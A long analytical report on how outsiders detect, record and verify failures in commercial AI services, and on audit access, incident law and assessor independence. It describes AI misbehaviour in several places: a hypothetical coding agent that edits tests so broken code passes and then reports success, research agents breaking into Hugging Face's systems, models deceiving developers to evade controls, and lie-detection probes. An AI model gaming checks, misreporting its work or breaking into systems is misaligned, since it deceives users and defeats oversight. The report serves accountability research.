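Anthropic disputes the write-up's account of hidden reasoning, and the write-up's own data support Anthropic's account. The write-up says that hiding the reasoning text "correlates precisely" with the decline, but estimated reasoning depth had fallen by about three quarters before the text began to disappear, and it did not fall further as the text disappeared. Hiding the text did make shallow reasoning harder for users to notice, which is a reasonable complaint.

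The write-up also suggests that Anthropic rationed reasoning at busy times. After 8 March, the longest hourly median signature was 8.8 times the length of the shortest, compared with 2.6 times before. But the longest median comes from only 13 blocks, recorded at one in the morning. Without the two hours with 50 blocks or fewer, the later ratio is also 2.6.

Only Anthropic can settle some other questions, such as how much the model reasoned in February. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* describes the signature as an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which explains why its length is a good guide to the amount of reasoning. The readable text is only a summary, so the estimate in characters is too low or too high, though the percentage fall may still be right. But a change in how Anthropic builds signatures would look the same as a change in how deeply the model reasons, and no setting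 reveals the raw reasoning.

It is also unclear what became of adaptive thinking, which the postmortem does not mention. *Thinking Depth Regression* suggests that Cherny's finding may have been a side effect of the lower default, a side effect of the bug, or a hypothesis that failed. Those five sessions used high effort, which rules out the lower default. Anthropic has not said which of the other two explanations is right.

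Users also cannot tell from the change itself why Anthropic made it. Many believed that the company was saving computing power, but less reasoning also saves time. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged demand had stretched its infrastructure but attributed the faults to specific technical causes.

The same article cites two outside measurements of code quality. The security firm TrustedSec reported a 47 per cent drop, in line with the complaints. Veracode, another security firm, found vulnerabilities in 52 per cent of Opus 4.7's coding tasks, against 51 per cent for the much older Opus 4.1. This difference of one percentage point is almost no evidence of the decline, though the article presents it as a sign of it.

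Asking the model does not help either, because it has no special access to the settings it runs under unless someone puts them in its input. An analyst quoted by Axios asked Claude and got the answer that Anthropic had reduced reasoning on all its products, including the ordinary chat website, but the postmortem lists only Claude Code and two related products.

Users could test part of Anthropic's explanation, although nobody seems to have published such a test. They control the effort setting, so they could run the same tasks at medium and high effort and compare the results. They can also edit Claude Code's system prompt, so they could test the effect of the length limits. InfoQ reports that one user found the length instructions still present after Anthropic said it had removed them, and it treats the success of that user's workaround as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. But the workaround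 targeted five problems at once, so its success is weak evidence about any one of them. A test such as B3IT would not have detected the changes, because none of them affected the endpoint.

The lower default lasted 34 days, the bug 15 days and the length limits four days. The postmortem came 50 days after the first change and 21 days after Laurenzo's report.

### When the log records the cause

*Thinking Depth Regression* reports that another user, Sean Swanson, analysed a second set of logs from the same spring, covering 119,866 requests, to find out why people were running through their usage limits so quickly. Anthropic's servers keep a temporary copy of a conversation, which makes the next message cheaper to process. Every copy in Swanson's logs lasted an hour until 5 March, but from 8 March most lasted five minutes. An Anthropic engineer confirmed that the company had changed this on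 purpose.

After the postmortem, the blog post withdrew this explanation and attributed the pattern to the 26 March bug. This seems wrong, since the shift began about three weeks before the bug. Swanson could identify the change because each request recorded how long its copy would last. Vanik had to infer reasoning depth because his logs did not record it.

### GPT-4o and Grok, 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. Within two days, users were posting screenshots in which it praised absurd business ideas and applauded someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day. On 2 May, it explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Its tests and a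 trial with a small group of users had gone well. A few expert testers had said the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI, which had no specific test for flattery, released the update anyway.

Grok's failures that year came largely from its instructions. In February, users got the chatbot to reveal a line in its system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A senior engineer at xAI said an employee had added the line without approval. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to the prompt and started publishing its prompts. After Grok praised Hitler in July, xAI said a software update had brought back old instructions for 16 hours, including one to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering.

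In February, users found the faulty instruction themselves, but only xAI could say who wrote it. Published prompts make such instructions easier to find, but outsiders still can't confirm that the published prompt is the one in use.

### Who found the cause

In most of these cases, outsiders established from the outputs that something had changed and roughly when, and the developer, which had the records of what had changed, then supplied the cause. Usually nobody independent has checked the developer's explanation. It may still be accurate, and Anthropic's postmortems admit a good deal that is embarrassing. But a company chooses what to include, and even a detailed account can omit something its own staff had reported, as with the missing explanation of adaptive thinking.

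Companies seem to fix a fault faster when a single answer is enough to reveal it. Flattery, praise for Hitler and stray Thai characters are obvious at a glance, and the companies took between 16 hours and eight days to deal with them. Misrouted requests and lower effort mostly made ordinary mistakes more frequent, and these faults lasted a month or more. The length limits are an exception, but Anthropic was already investigating complaints when it introduced them.

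These cases are a biased sample, because a failure gets a postmortem only if people notice it and the developer confirms it. *The Claude Code Nerf* counts five episodes of complaints about Claude in eight months and says that each turned out to be a real bug. But suppose users report 50 declines, 15 are real, and developers publish postmortems for five. Every postmortem would confirm a real decline, even though 35 of the 50 reported declines weren't real. Users could perceive a decline that didn't happen because, as Axios mentions, people get used to a model that once amazed them and begin to notice its flaws.

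The other ten real declines would produce only complaints, and failures that nobody noticed would produce none. Users on Reddit, quoted by InfoQ, say that Claude Code hands some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than people expect, and that users can see this only in its detailed logs. The postmortem does not address this. Someone working directly with Claude Code may notice and correct the weaker work, but in an automated pipeline the error may surface several tasks later, when it is much harder to trace.

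## The data and tools that monitoring needs

Ben Vanik could measure Claude Code's decline because the program saves every session on the user's computer. Few outsiders have such complete records. In surveys, people who monitor AI systems report that the data they need is often missing, scattered or private.

### What practitioners lack

For the NIST study of monitoring, Rao and colleagues consulted about 200 outside experts, along with staff from more than ten US federal agencies, in workshops in April and May 2025. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks, and passages from the 87 papers, into neglected areas, known obstacles and open questions. The study shows what practitioners find difficult but not how common or serious each difficulty is.

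Participants had no agreed standard for what to measure or what to do when a measurement looks wrong. Public incident databases also each use their own criteria. The correct answers needed to check a model's outputs are often unavailable because they arrive late, cost too much to collect or don't exist.

Logs are usually fragmented because one request can pass through several machines and companies. An investigator tracing a failed request has to match entries from different logs, which is hard if the entries share no request number. When several agents work together, communication delays also make it impossible to record all their states at the same instant.

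Developers do not know how businesses use their models unless the businesses tell them, and businesses cannot see inside the models or check what outside applications do with their data. Some businesses do not know which AI services their staff use, because employees use personal accounts.

Companies have little incentive to build monitoring tools or publish monitoring data. Monitoring is expensive, especially for long agent tasks or when people must check the results, and vendors won't build the tools unless customers will pay for them. Publishing the data can expose a company to lawsuits or reveal trade secrets.

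Rao and colleagues leave open how to balance automated monitoring with human checks. The statistics of rare failures suggest a partial answer, which is for software to read everything while people label a random sample and check any flag before someone acts on it. Complaints and pop-up surveys can't replace the random sample. As one participant pointed out, most people ignore such surveys, and those who respond tend to be unhappy.

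### The tools in use

Plenty of monitoring software exists, but most of it is made for whoever runs the system. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 academic studies and 36 industry publications. The tools that appeared most often were Prometheus, which collects measurements from running software; Grafana, which displays them; MLflow, which tracks models through development and use; and Evidently, which checks for changes in data and falls in performance. All four are free and open source. An outsider could use them to store and plot the results of a daily test, but could not connect them to a provider's servers.

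There is little evidence that monitoring methods work in practice. Only 13 per cent of the publications in the review tested a method in industry or with practitioners, and nearly a quarter offered at most a small example. Few methods were highly automated, so engineers still had to set many alarm thresholds by hand. The review excluded large language models, so its findings apply most directly to older systems such as fraud detectors.

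Nearly half of the publications described monitoring that works without knowing the correct answers. Such methods often look for shifts in the data instead. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) explains why a shift alone cannot identify a cause. In its example, a website uses a model to predict which customers will leave, and the monitor reports a sudden drop in page visits by younger users. The site may have run a campaign aimed at older shoppers, which is harmless. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger people shop, in which case the model needs retraining. Or someone may have changed the data format and corrupted the model's input. The alert looks the same in each case, so an engineer needs error logs, the marketing calendar and market news to find the cause.

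Leest and colleagues, who reviewed 94 studies, add that companies often keep such knowledge in chat threads and personal notes. Outsiders rarely see it. For the programmer testing Larch, the equivalent would be a dated list of releases and server problems.

In an older survey, *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) catalogued 390 tools for auditors, including outside auditors, up to September 2023 and interviewed 35 practitioners. About 190 of the tools helped set or manage standards, and about 120 measured performance. Just over 40 helped auditors collect data themselves, and about a dozen gave them controlled access to a company's models or data. Companies had built three quarters of the controlled-access tools but only 19 per cent of the data-collection tools.

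Auditors who collected their own data often wrote programs to copy it from websites, and these programs kept breaking. Companies that offered controlled access often required auditors to explain their plans in advance, which could give the companies time to prepare. One journalist said that inside access "can actually be a trap" because it shows so little.

Testing tools have improved a great deal since the survey. Petri, B3IT and the methods for tracing agents' failures are all newer, but none of them provides records of real use.

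Tools also help only while the checker can keep using them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 African evaluation projects and three international testing exercises. Groups that designed their own evaluations but did not control the computers, funding or model access were at most partly independent. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran any of the models. Continued access is particularly important for monitoring, which requires repeating the same test after every update. A group that relies on free credits from a developer cannot continue its series of results if the developer withdraws the credits.

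### What each purpose needs

The minimum requirements depend on what the checker wants to establish.

| Purpose | Data | Access | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a change | Answers to the same prompts from two periods | Black-box | A scheduled script and a test that compares two samples |
| Estimate a failure rate | A random sample of the relevant uses, partly labelled by hand | Black-box for a chosen set of tasks; users' or the provider's records for real use | A judge model or checking program, with a correction for its errors |
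| Confirm one incident | The full record of the incident, and separate evidence of the outcome | None beyond that evidence if the outcome left a trace; otherwise black-box access to the same version | A way to inspect the outcome or repeat the request |
| Locate a cause | Transcripts with tool calls, and a dated list of changes | A working copy whose parts the checker can change one at a time, or the provider's records | Software that replays a run from a chosen step |

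*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tests whether more data can make up for less access. The researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks, and varied the number of queries, the probe's size and its access to the model's internals.

One task was to estimate how differently a simple classifier treats two groups of people. Except with very small probes, extra queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, whereas deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference in treatment is a property of the outputs. Failure rates in general are too, so an outsider can estimate them without seeing inside the model.

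Another task was to catch a developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. A probe given only the classifier's final yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, no matter how many answers it was given. It improved only when it had access to the score behind each answer and the model's internal layers.

The third task was to detect lies told by four open-weight language models. The scores measure discrimination, as for Epic's sepsis model, so guessing would score 0.5. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to internal layers, the probes averaged 0.90. With access to one internal layer, they averaged 0.92 using only 100 transcripts, a thirtieth of the data. Even with full access and all the data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that the probes had not been trained on. An auditor who does not know what kind of failure to expect can't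 rely on deeper access to find it.

The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs, so the exact trade-offs would differ for a commercial chatbot.

### A usable failure record

A screenshot can show that something went wrong, but it seldom gives other people enough information to verify the failure. Naveed and colleagues recommend that monitors record model versions, other components, configurations and operating parameters. Someone outside the company also needs enough detail to reproduce the failure. The programmer's record of one failure might look like this.

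| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Everything the system received, including earlier messages and files | "Fix the date error in the invoice module", with a copy of the code |
| Output | The full answer, unedited | The changed code and the message "All tests pass" |
| Standard broken | What should have happened, and the evidence that it did not | 3 of 12 tests fail when she runs them |
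| Time | Date, time zone and the time of each message | 14 October 2026, 09:12 to 09:31 UTC |
| Version | Model name, product release and any fingerprint | Larch 3, release 3.4.1, no fingerprint |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, temperature, length limits, and which are defaults | Medium effort (default) |
| Tool calls | Each call and its result, in order | 41 calls, one of which timed out |
| Environment | Operating system, libraries, type of account and region | Linux, business account, London |
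| Repetitions | All runs, including those that worked | Failed in 7 of 10 runs |
| Reproduction | The files and commands needed to try again | A script and a saved copy of the project |

Even those of these fields that seem minor can be needed to detect a failure. The Claude Code bug of March 2026 affected only sessions that had sat idle for more than an hour, so a record without the time of each message would not have shown the pattern. The record also needs the default settings, because a company can change them without the user doing anything.

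Other people can use the number of repetitions to decide how many times to run the test when they try to reproduce a failure. If a failure occurs in one run out of ten, someone who tries three times will probably not see it and may conclude that the report was wrong.

### When the provider withholds information

The version field is often the hardest to fill in. Auditors told Ojewale and colleagues that companies often omitted or only partly disclosed details such as model versions. Without these details, an outsider has to mix results from different systems. Suppose an update raises the failure rate from 2 to 6 per cent, but the provider sends only a quarter of requests to the updated version. The outsider sees an overall rise from 2 to 3 per cent, which, as calculated earlier, takes about 1,750 tests to detect. If every answer carried a version label, the outsider could detect the increase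 from about 140 of the updated version's answers, which would take about 560 requests to collect.

A label also has to distinguish changes that affect the output from those that don't. One dated OpenAI model name came with 129 fingerprint codes in two months, so 560 requests would give an average of only about four answers per code. Providers would need to say which codes mark changes that affect the output. Attestation could then prove that the labels were accurate.

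A missing model version can also prevent anyone from testing a suspected cause. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal and colleagues, so they could not rerun the incident with one thing changed to see whether the model would do the same again.

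Withholding a model's reasoning text makes it harder to attribute a failure to its cause, but has less effect on detecting the failure. A checker can see that an agent deleted the wrong folder, or that a booking does not exist, without knowing what the model wrote beforehand. But if a user had told the agent to keep the folder, the reasoning might show whether the agent disobeyed by deciding to ignore the user or made a mistake, such as losing the instruction or confusing two folders with similar names.

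Hidden reasoning also makes it harder to notice when a model starts to think less. Vanik had to estimate this change from the length of encrypted signatures. Even complete reasoning text is imperfect evidence, because a model may not write down everything that influenced it. A summary may also leave out the important sentence. Rao and colleagues cite research in which monitors that read a model's reasoning showed early promise. According to the same research, developers may have to accept slightly weaker or more expensive models to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring.

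Providers have legitimate reasons for some secrecy. Goyal and colleagues note that people can use even ordinary access to copy a model's abilities or extract its training data. This risk justifies hiding a model's reasoning more than hiding its version labels, since a label can show that something changed without revealing what.

### What aggregate analysis reveals

A good failure record can also expose the person who made it. Rao and colleagues point out that the times and details in an incident report may identify a user even without a name. For a single report, the investigator can replace private details with invented ones and rerun the request to check that the failure still occurs, but nobody could do this by hand for millions of conversations.

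Developers have instead built tools that summarise conversations automatically. The best documented is Anthropic's, which the company introduced in *Clio* (2024) and now calls Anthropic Insights. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, describe its main steps:

1. A small language model extracts features of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details.
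2. Software groups similar conversations and drops groups that are too small, for example those with fewer than 50.
3. A larger model writes a title and a two-sentence summary of each group.
4. Another model scores each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, and 3 or more is acceptable.

A developer's analysis of conversations can show what people use a model for, which outsiders otherwise have to guess. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75 per cent of US conversations touched on politics, policy or social issues, and 0.51 per cent were specifically about elections or voting. Someone testing chatbots on election questions could use such figures to make the test resemble real use.

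The same method is much weaker for rare events. Anthropic found that about 0.002 per cent of conversations broke its election rules, or about five in a sample of 250,000. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly two to twelve per 250,000, and all five cases could be false alarms.

Grouping can also hide rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear about 25 times in the sample, too few to form a group of 50 even if the software put every case together. The software probably wouldn't put them together, because a server fault can spoil answers on any subject. The tool also can't confirm a single incident, since Anthropic says it never analyses a specific individual's or customer's behaviour.

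These protections can fail. Annamalai and colleagues tested a local copy of Clio with invented medical conversations and showed that an attacker who could add conversations to the data could extract a target's medical history in up to 65 per cent of cases. An outside privacy audit commissioned by Anthropic had failed to identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that it did not consider this type of attacker.

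*Urania* (2025) proposes a similar tool with a formal guarantee called *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one conversation can affect the published results. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of conversations that differ in only one conversation, and let $M$ be the tool. In the simplest version of the guarantee, every possible set of results $S$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

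A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with a given conversation in the data as without it. Such results can still help estimate how common a behaviour is, but they can never be strong evidence that a particular incident happened. Anyone who wants to confirm an incident needs the record itself, and therefore the consent of someone who holds it.

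### How outsiders obtain conversations

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) describes a pilot in which outside researchers chose the questions for the company's tool. Groups at Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 conversations from the Claude app. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the same number from Claude Code, from before and after the release of a new model. Anthropic also published the aggregate data.

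A sample like METR's can reveal a change in real use, although a new model may also change what people ask for. But Anthropic collected the data, paid for the analysis and reviewed every group's summary before the researchers saw it. The pilot also left out Team, Enterprise and API customers, so it could not have revealed a failure that affected only businesses. By Adan and colleagues' standard, the researchers had considerable control over the design but almost none over the infrastructure.

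Users can also give researchers their conversations directly. Ojewale and colleagues describe earlier, similar projects for social media, such as Mozilla's YouTube Regrets, in which people reported videos that the site had recommended. Donated conversations can include full transcripts, and researchers can ask the donors what happened next. But volunteers may differ from other users and may leave out conversations that embarrass them, so donations are better for finding and confirming failures than for estimating how common they are.

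Public collections such as WildChat, which contains conversations people had with chatbots, let researchers investigate any question without the developer's permission. Anthropic says such collections contain more casual use than its own data. They also become outdated quickly, because old conversations can't show how this month's model behaves. Links to shared chats are more current, but they include only chats that users chose to share.

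Businesses may become a better source of data. Some pay for *zero data retention*, which means the developer does not keep their conversations. This makes it hard to detect misuse such as the theft of an employee's login. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announces a system for detecting misuse that would keep the data in cloud storage controlled by the customer. If customers can also read the stored records, a hospital or bank could use them to investigate a failure, or let an outside investigator examine them on its premises. It would still need to protect the patients or clients whose details they contain.

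## Access, reporting duties and oversight of the checkers

Almost anyone who tests a commercial AI service from outside needs an account, which the provider can close. The provider's terms of service, as well as the law, therefore determine what outside testers may do.

### Permission to test

The programmer who runs forty old bugs through Larch every week looks like any other customer, so her tests are unlikely to be blocked. An auditing agent that deliberately makes harmful requests can look like a criminal, because filters check requests without information about the reasons for them. Rules meant to deter misuse can therefore stop the agent's legitimate tests.

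*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) reports that some researchers fear suspension or legal action if they evaluate AI systems, red-team them (attack them to find weaknesses) or publish the results. Some companies offer researchers special access, but the paper considers these programmes a poor substitute for independent access because they represent few communities, have too little money and are not independent of the companies' interests.

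The paper asks major developers to commit to a *safe harbour*, a promise not to punish good-faith research. The promise would include legal protection from lawsuits and technical protection for researchers' accounts. AI as Normal Technology's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* explains why both are necessary. Researchers protected only from lawsuits could still lose their accounts, which would end their tests just as a lawsuit would. The legal risk is real. OpenAI tried to have a New York Times lawsuit dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

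A company can reasonably object that anyone seeking help with a cyberattack could call it research. Legal protection can depend on conduct, such as whether the person reported the flaw responsibly, because a court reviews the case afterwards. A filter has to decide immediately, so technical protection would probably require either advance registration for researchers or a quick appeal to a person who can restore an account.

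The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models already contains a limited safe harbour. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing private data, and not to delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases. But the code is voluntary, and the chapter concerns large-scale dangers from the most capable models, so it would do little for someone testing whether a chatbot gets refund policies wrong.

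### One flaw report, from discovery to fix

Suppose the programmer notices that when Larch cannot fix a bug, it sometimes edits the test so the broken code passes, then tells her the bug is fixed. It does this in 7 of 10 attempts. She saves the transcripts, the version number and a copy of the project.

She now has to find someone to tell. If she had found a way to steal other customers' files, she could have followed the software industry's decades-old routine of reporting a security hole privately and publishing it after a fix or an agreed deadline. But her report doesn't involve a break-in, so a security team may close it as out of scope, and customer support may treat it as one more complaint. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a flaw-reporting scheme for AI.

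If the report reaches an engineer, they have to reproduce the failure, but Larch may have changed since then or the engineer may have a different default setting. Even a reproducible report can be overlooked among others, as complaints from Claude users were at first in August 2025.

Someone then has to take responsibility for fixing the problem. Larch's maker may find that its own instructions to the model are fine and that the underlying model cheats, which only the model's developer can fix by retraining it. Other products that use the same model probably have the flaw too. The programmer does not know which products those are, and the developer may see no reason to alert their makers before it has a fix.

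Larch's maker may add an instruction against editing tests and close the report as fixed. The programmer should then rerun her ten cases and some new ones, because the instruction may have stopped only the version of the cheating she described. Waymo's first software fix did not end its school bus violations, and people learned this because the cameras kept filming. Unless the reporter or someone else keeps testing, a report marked "fixed" shows only that the company made a change, and the failure may continue.

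A researcher who reports a failure to the company that runs the model may also want to warn other users. If she and the company never agreed on a deadline for going public, the company can keep asking for more time indefinitely, and she has to either stay silent or risk losing her account by warning them.

### What developers must report by law

Laws on AI incidents require the developer or provider to report them. The table lists the main rules as adopted, along with the EU's later postponement.

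| Rule | Who reports | To whom | How soon | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | A national market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | The model's provider | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 2 August 2025 |
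| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | The state | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire or who gets a loan, to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. They will apply first to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and later to AI built into products that already have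 their own safety laws.

Article 73 also requires a provider to investigate after a serious incident. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This restriction would help with attribution, since it is meant to stop a provider from replacing the faulty version before anyone can test it, as the developer did in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's invented case.

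California's SB 53 covers much rarer events. It defines a "critical safety incident" as any of the following: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the state. But the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot compare a company's account with other evidence.

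None of the four rules requires anyone outside the company to verify an incident report. Authorities can ask questions and investigate, and the European Commission can itself evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, points out that the Act mentions access through a programming interface and "further appropriate technical means and tools", including source code. Draft rules that it commented on in April would add model weights, the servers that host a model, and every level of access the provider's own employees have. This explicit wording would leave companies less room to dispute in court what the Commission may see.

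Illinois goes further than California and New York. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that SB 315, signed in July, will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. The duty begins on 1 January 2028.

Most of the failures that outsiders have detected would not trigger any of these duties. Claude Code's decline in spring 2026 wasted programmers' time, but it did not kill anyone or disrupt a power station. Even the agents' break-in to Hugging Face's systems might fall outside SB 53, because nobody was injured, unless the models had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. Reporting laws therefore do little to help detect ordinary failures. A contract that promises a level of service may be more useful for these failures, because the customer can demand records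 or a refund when the service falls short.

### What paid assessors do

Companies also hire outside assessors, or give them access, to examine their models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes three functions for these assessors.

*Confirmation* means checking the developer's own work. An assessor may rerun the developer's tests, judge whether they measure what they are supposed to, or examine whether the evidence supports the conclusion. *Robustness* means testing the same safety claim with different methods, including deliberate attacks. *Supplementation* means providing expertise the developer lacks, for instance in biology.

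Only the first two can verify a claim independently. A biologist who helps design a company's test does useful work, but the public can learn little about whether the test was sound from a later statement that "outside experts took part." Confirmation has limits too, because an assessor who correctly reruns a flawed test will get the same flawed result.

The Forum's account covers extreme risks, such as help with biological weapons, and explicitly excludes general model performance. Paid assessors therefore rarely look for the everyday failures that customers complain about.

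Brundage and colleagues propose a broader kind of audit that covers unreliable behaviour and harm to users as well as misuse and theft. Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the institute AVERI in January 2026 with this paper as its founding framework. The paper grades audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At level 1, which they consider the best current practice, the auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information and looks at the company as a whole. At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

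Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and want the findings to lapse automatically when those conditions change. They suggest continuous automated monitoring for this purpose. Cheap black-box tests such as B3IT could help, though they cannot show whether a change did harm. If an auditor approved a service in March and a test detected a shift in its outputs in May, readers of the audit would know that the approval might no longer apply.

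*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers a prototype assurance process for organisations that use AI but do not build frontier models. Borrowing from accountancy, it distinguishes an audit, which evaluates results after the fact, from *assurance*, which also examines how people built and run the system and suggests improvements. The assessor uses a chart of who is responsible for what, a set of interview questions, a grid for scoring each stage from the original idea to monitoring in use, and a report template.

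The framework's designers tried it on a private company's tool for labelling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, then interviewed six experts. The early results were favourable, but the designers ran both trials themselves. The trials do not show whether two assessors working separately would give the same system the same score, which is a basic requirement for comparing systems.

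### Who pays, and who chooses

In most paid assessments, the company under examination chooses the assessor and pays the bill. This is a problem even if every assessor is honest. Suppose each auditor has an 80 per cent chance of finding a serious fault. A faulty system then has a 20 per cent chance of passing one audit. If the company can quietly commission $k$ audits and publish only the best, and the auditors' errors are independent, the chance of at least one clean report is

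$$1 - 0.8^k,$$

which is 49 per cent with three auditors. Brundage and colleagues' standard terms of engagement are meant to stop this kind of shopping. A public register of audits, with an entry made before each audit begins, would also help, because readers could see which reports never appeared.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, so that no assessor depends on one client. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum could start the fund. That would be quick, but the Forum belongs to the companies, so the arrangement would be convincing only if somebody else chose the assessors. Philanthropy, the main alternative so far, is unpredictable, and Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism,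 a movement whose donors have funded much work on AI risk.

### The dispute over depth of access

In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack became public, the heads of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations, which gave them narrower access than Altman had promised.

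| Assessor | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; limits on using what employees tell them |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults | Six weeks; no fee; no publishing about internal-only models |
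| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its access in unusual detail. Transluce's staff will see the raw reasoning of some models and a large number of old transcripts. OpenAI approves each member of staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for confidential material to be cut from the report. Transluce otherwise keeps editorial control, will publish which requests OpenAI declined, and can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

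NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She argues that outsiders learn from employees what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list.

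Developers generally argue for limiting assessors' access on grounds of security, confidentiality and the resources required. If a powerful model's weights leaked, a criminal could run it without safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need. It adds that full replication takes a lot of time and computing power, and that few organisations can do the work well.

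Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, which questioning the model would not reveal. The computer scientist Thorsten Holz writes in *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta deserve credit for disclosing that research models had broken into other organisations' systems, but that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify this.

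Both sides are partly right, because the access an assessor needs depends on the question. An outsider can estimate how often a released service fails from its outputs, and Goyal and colleagues found that extra queries helped more than deeper access with a question of that kind. To find out what a company's unreleased agents did last month, an assessor needs the company's logs. The strength of the security argument also depends on how the company grants access. An assessor working on the company's own machines, on site, cannot easily take the model's weights away, so security is a weaker reason to refuse this kind of access than to refuse to hand over a copy of the weights. Security does not justify preventing an assessor from talking freely to staff, though confidentiality might.

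Even when assessors work on site, the company decides which models and records they see, and it can withhold the one that matters. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may request cuts to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a cut or a refusal limited its conclusions, so readers can at least see where evidence is missing.

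### Conflicts of interest

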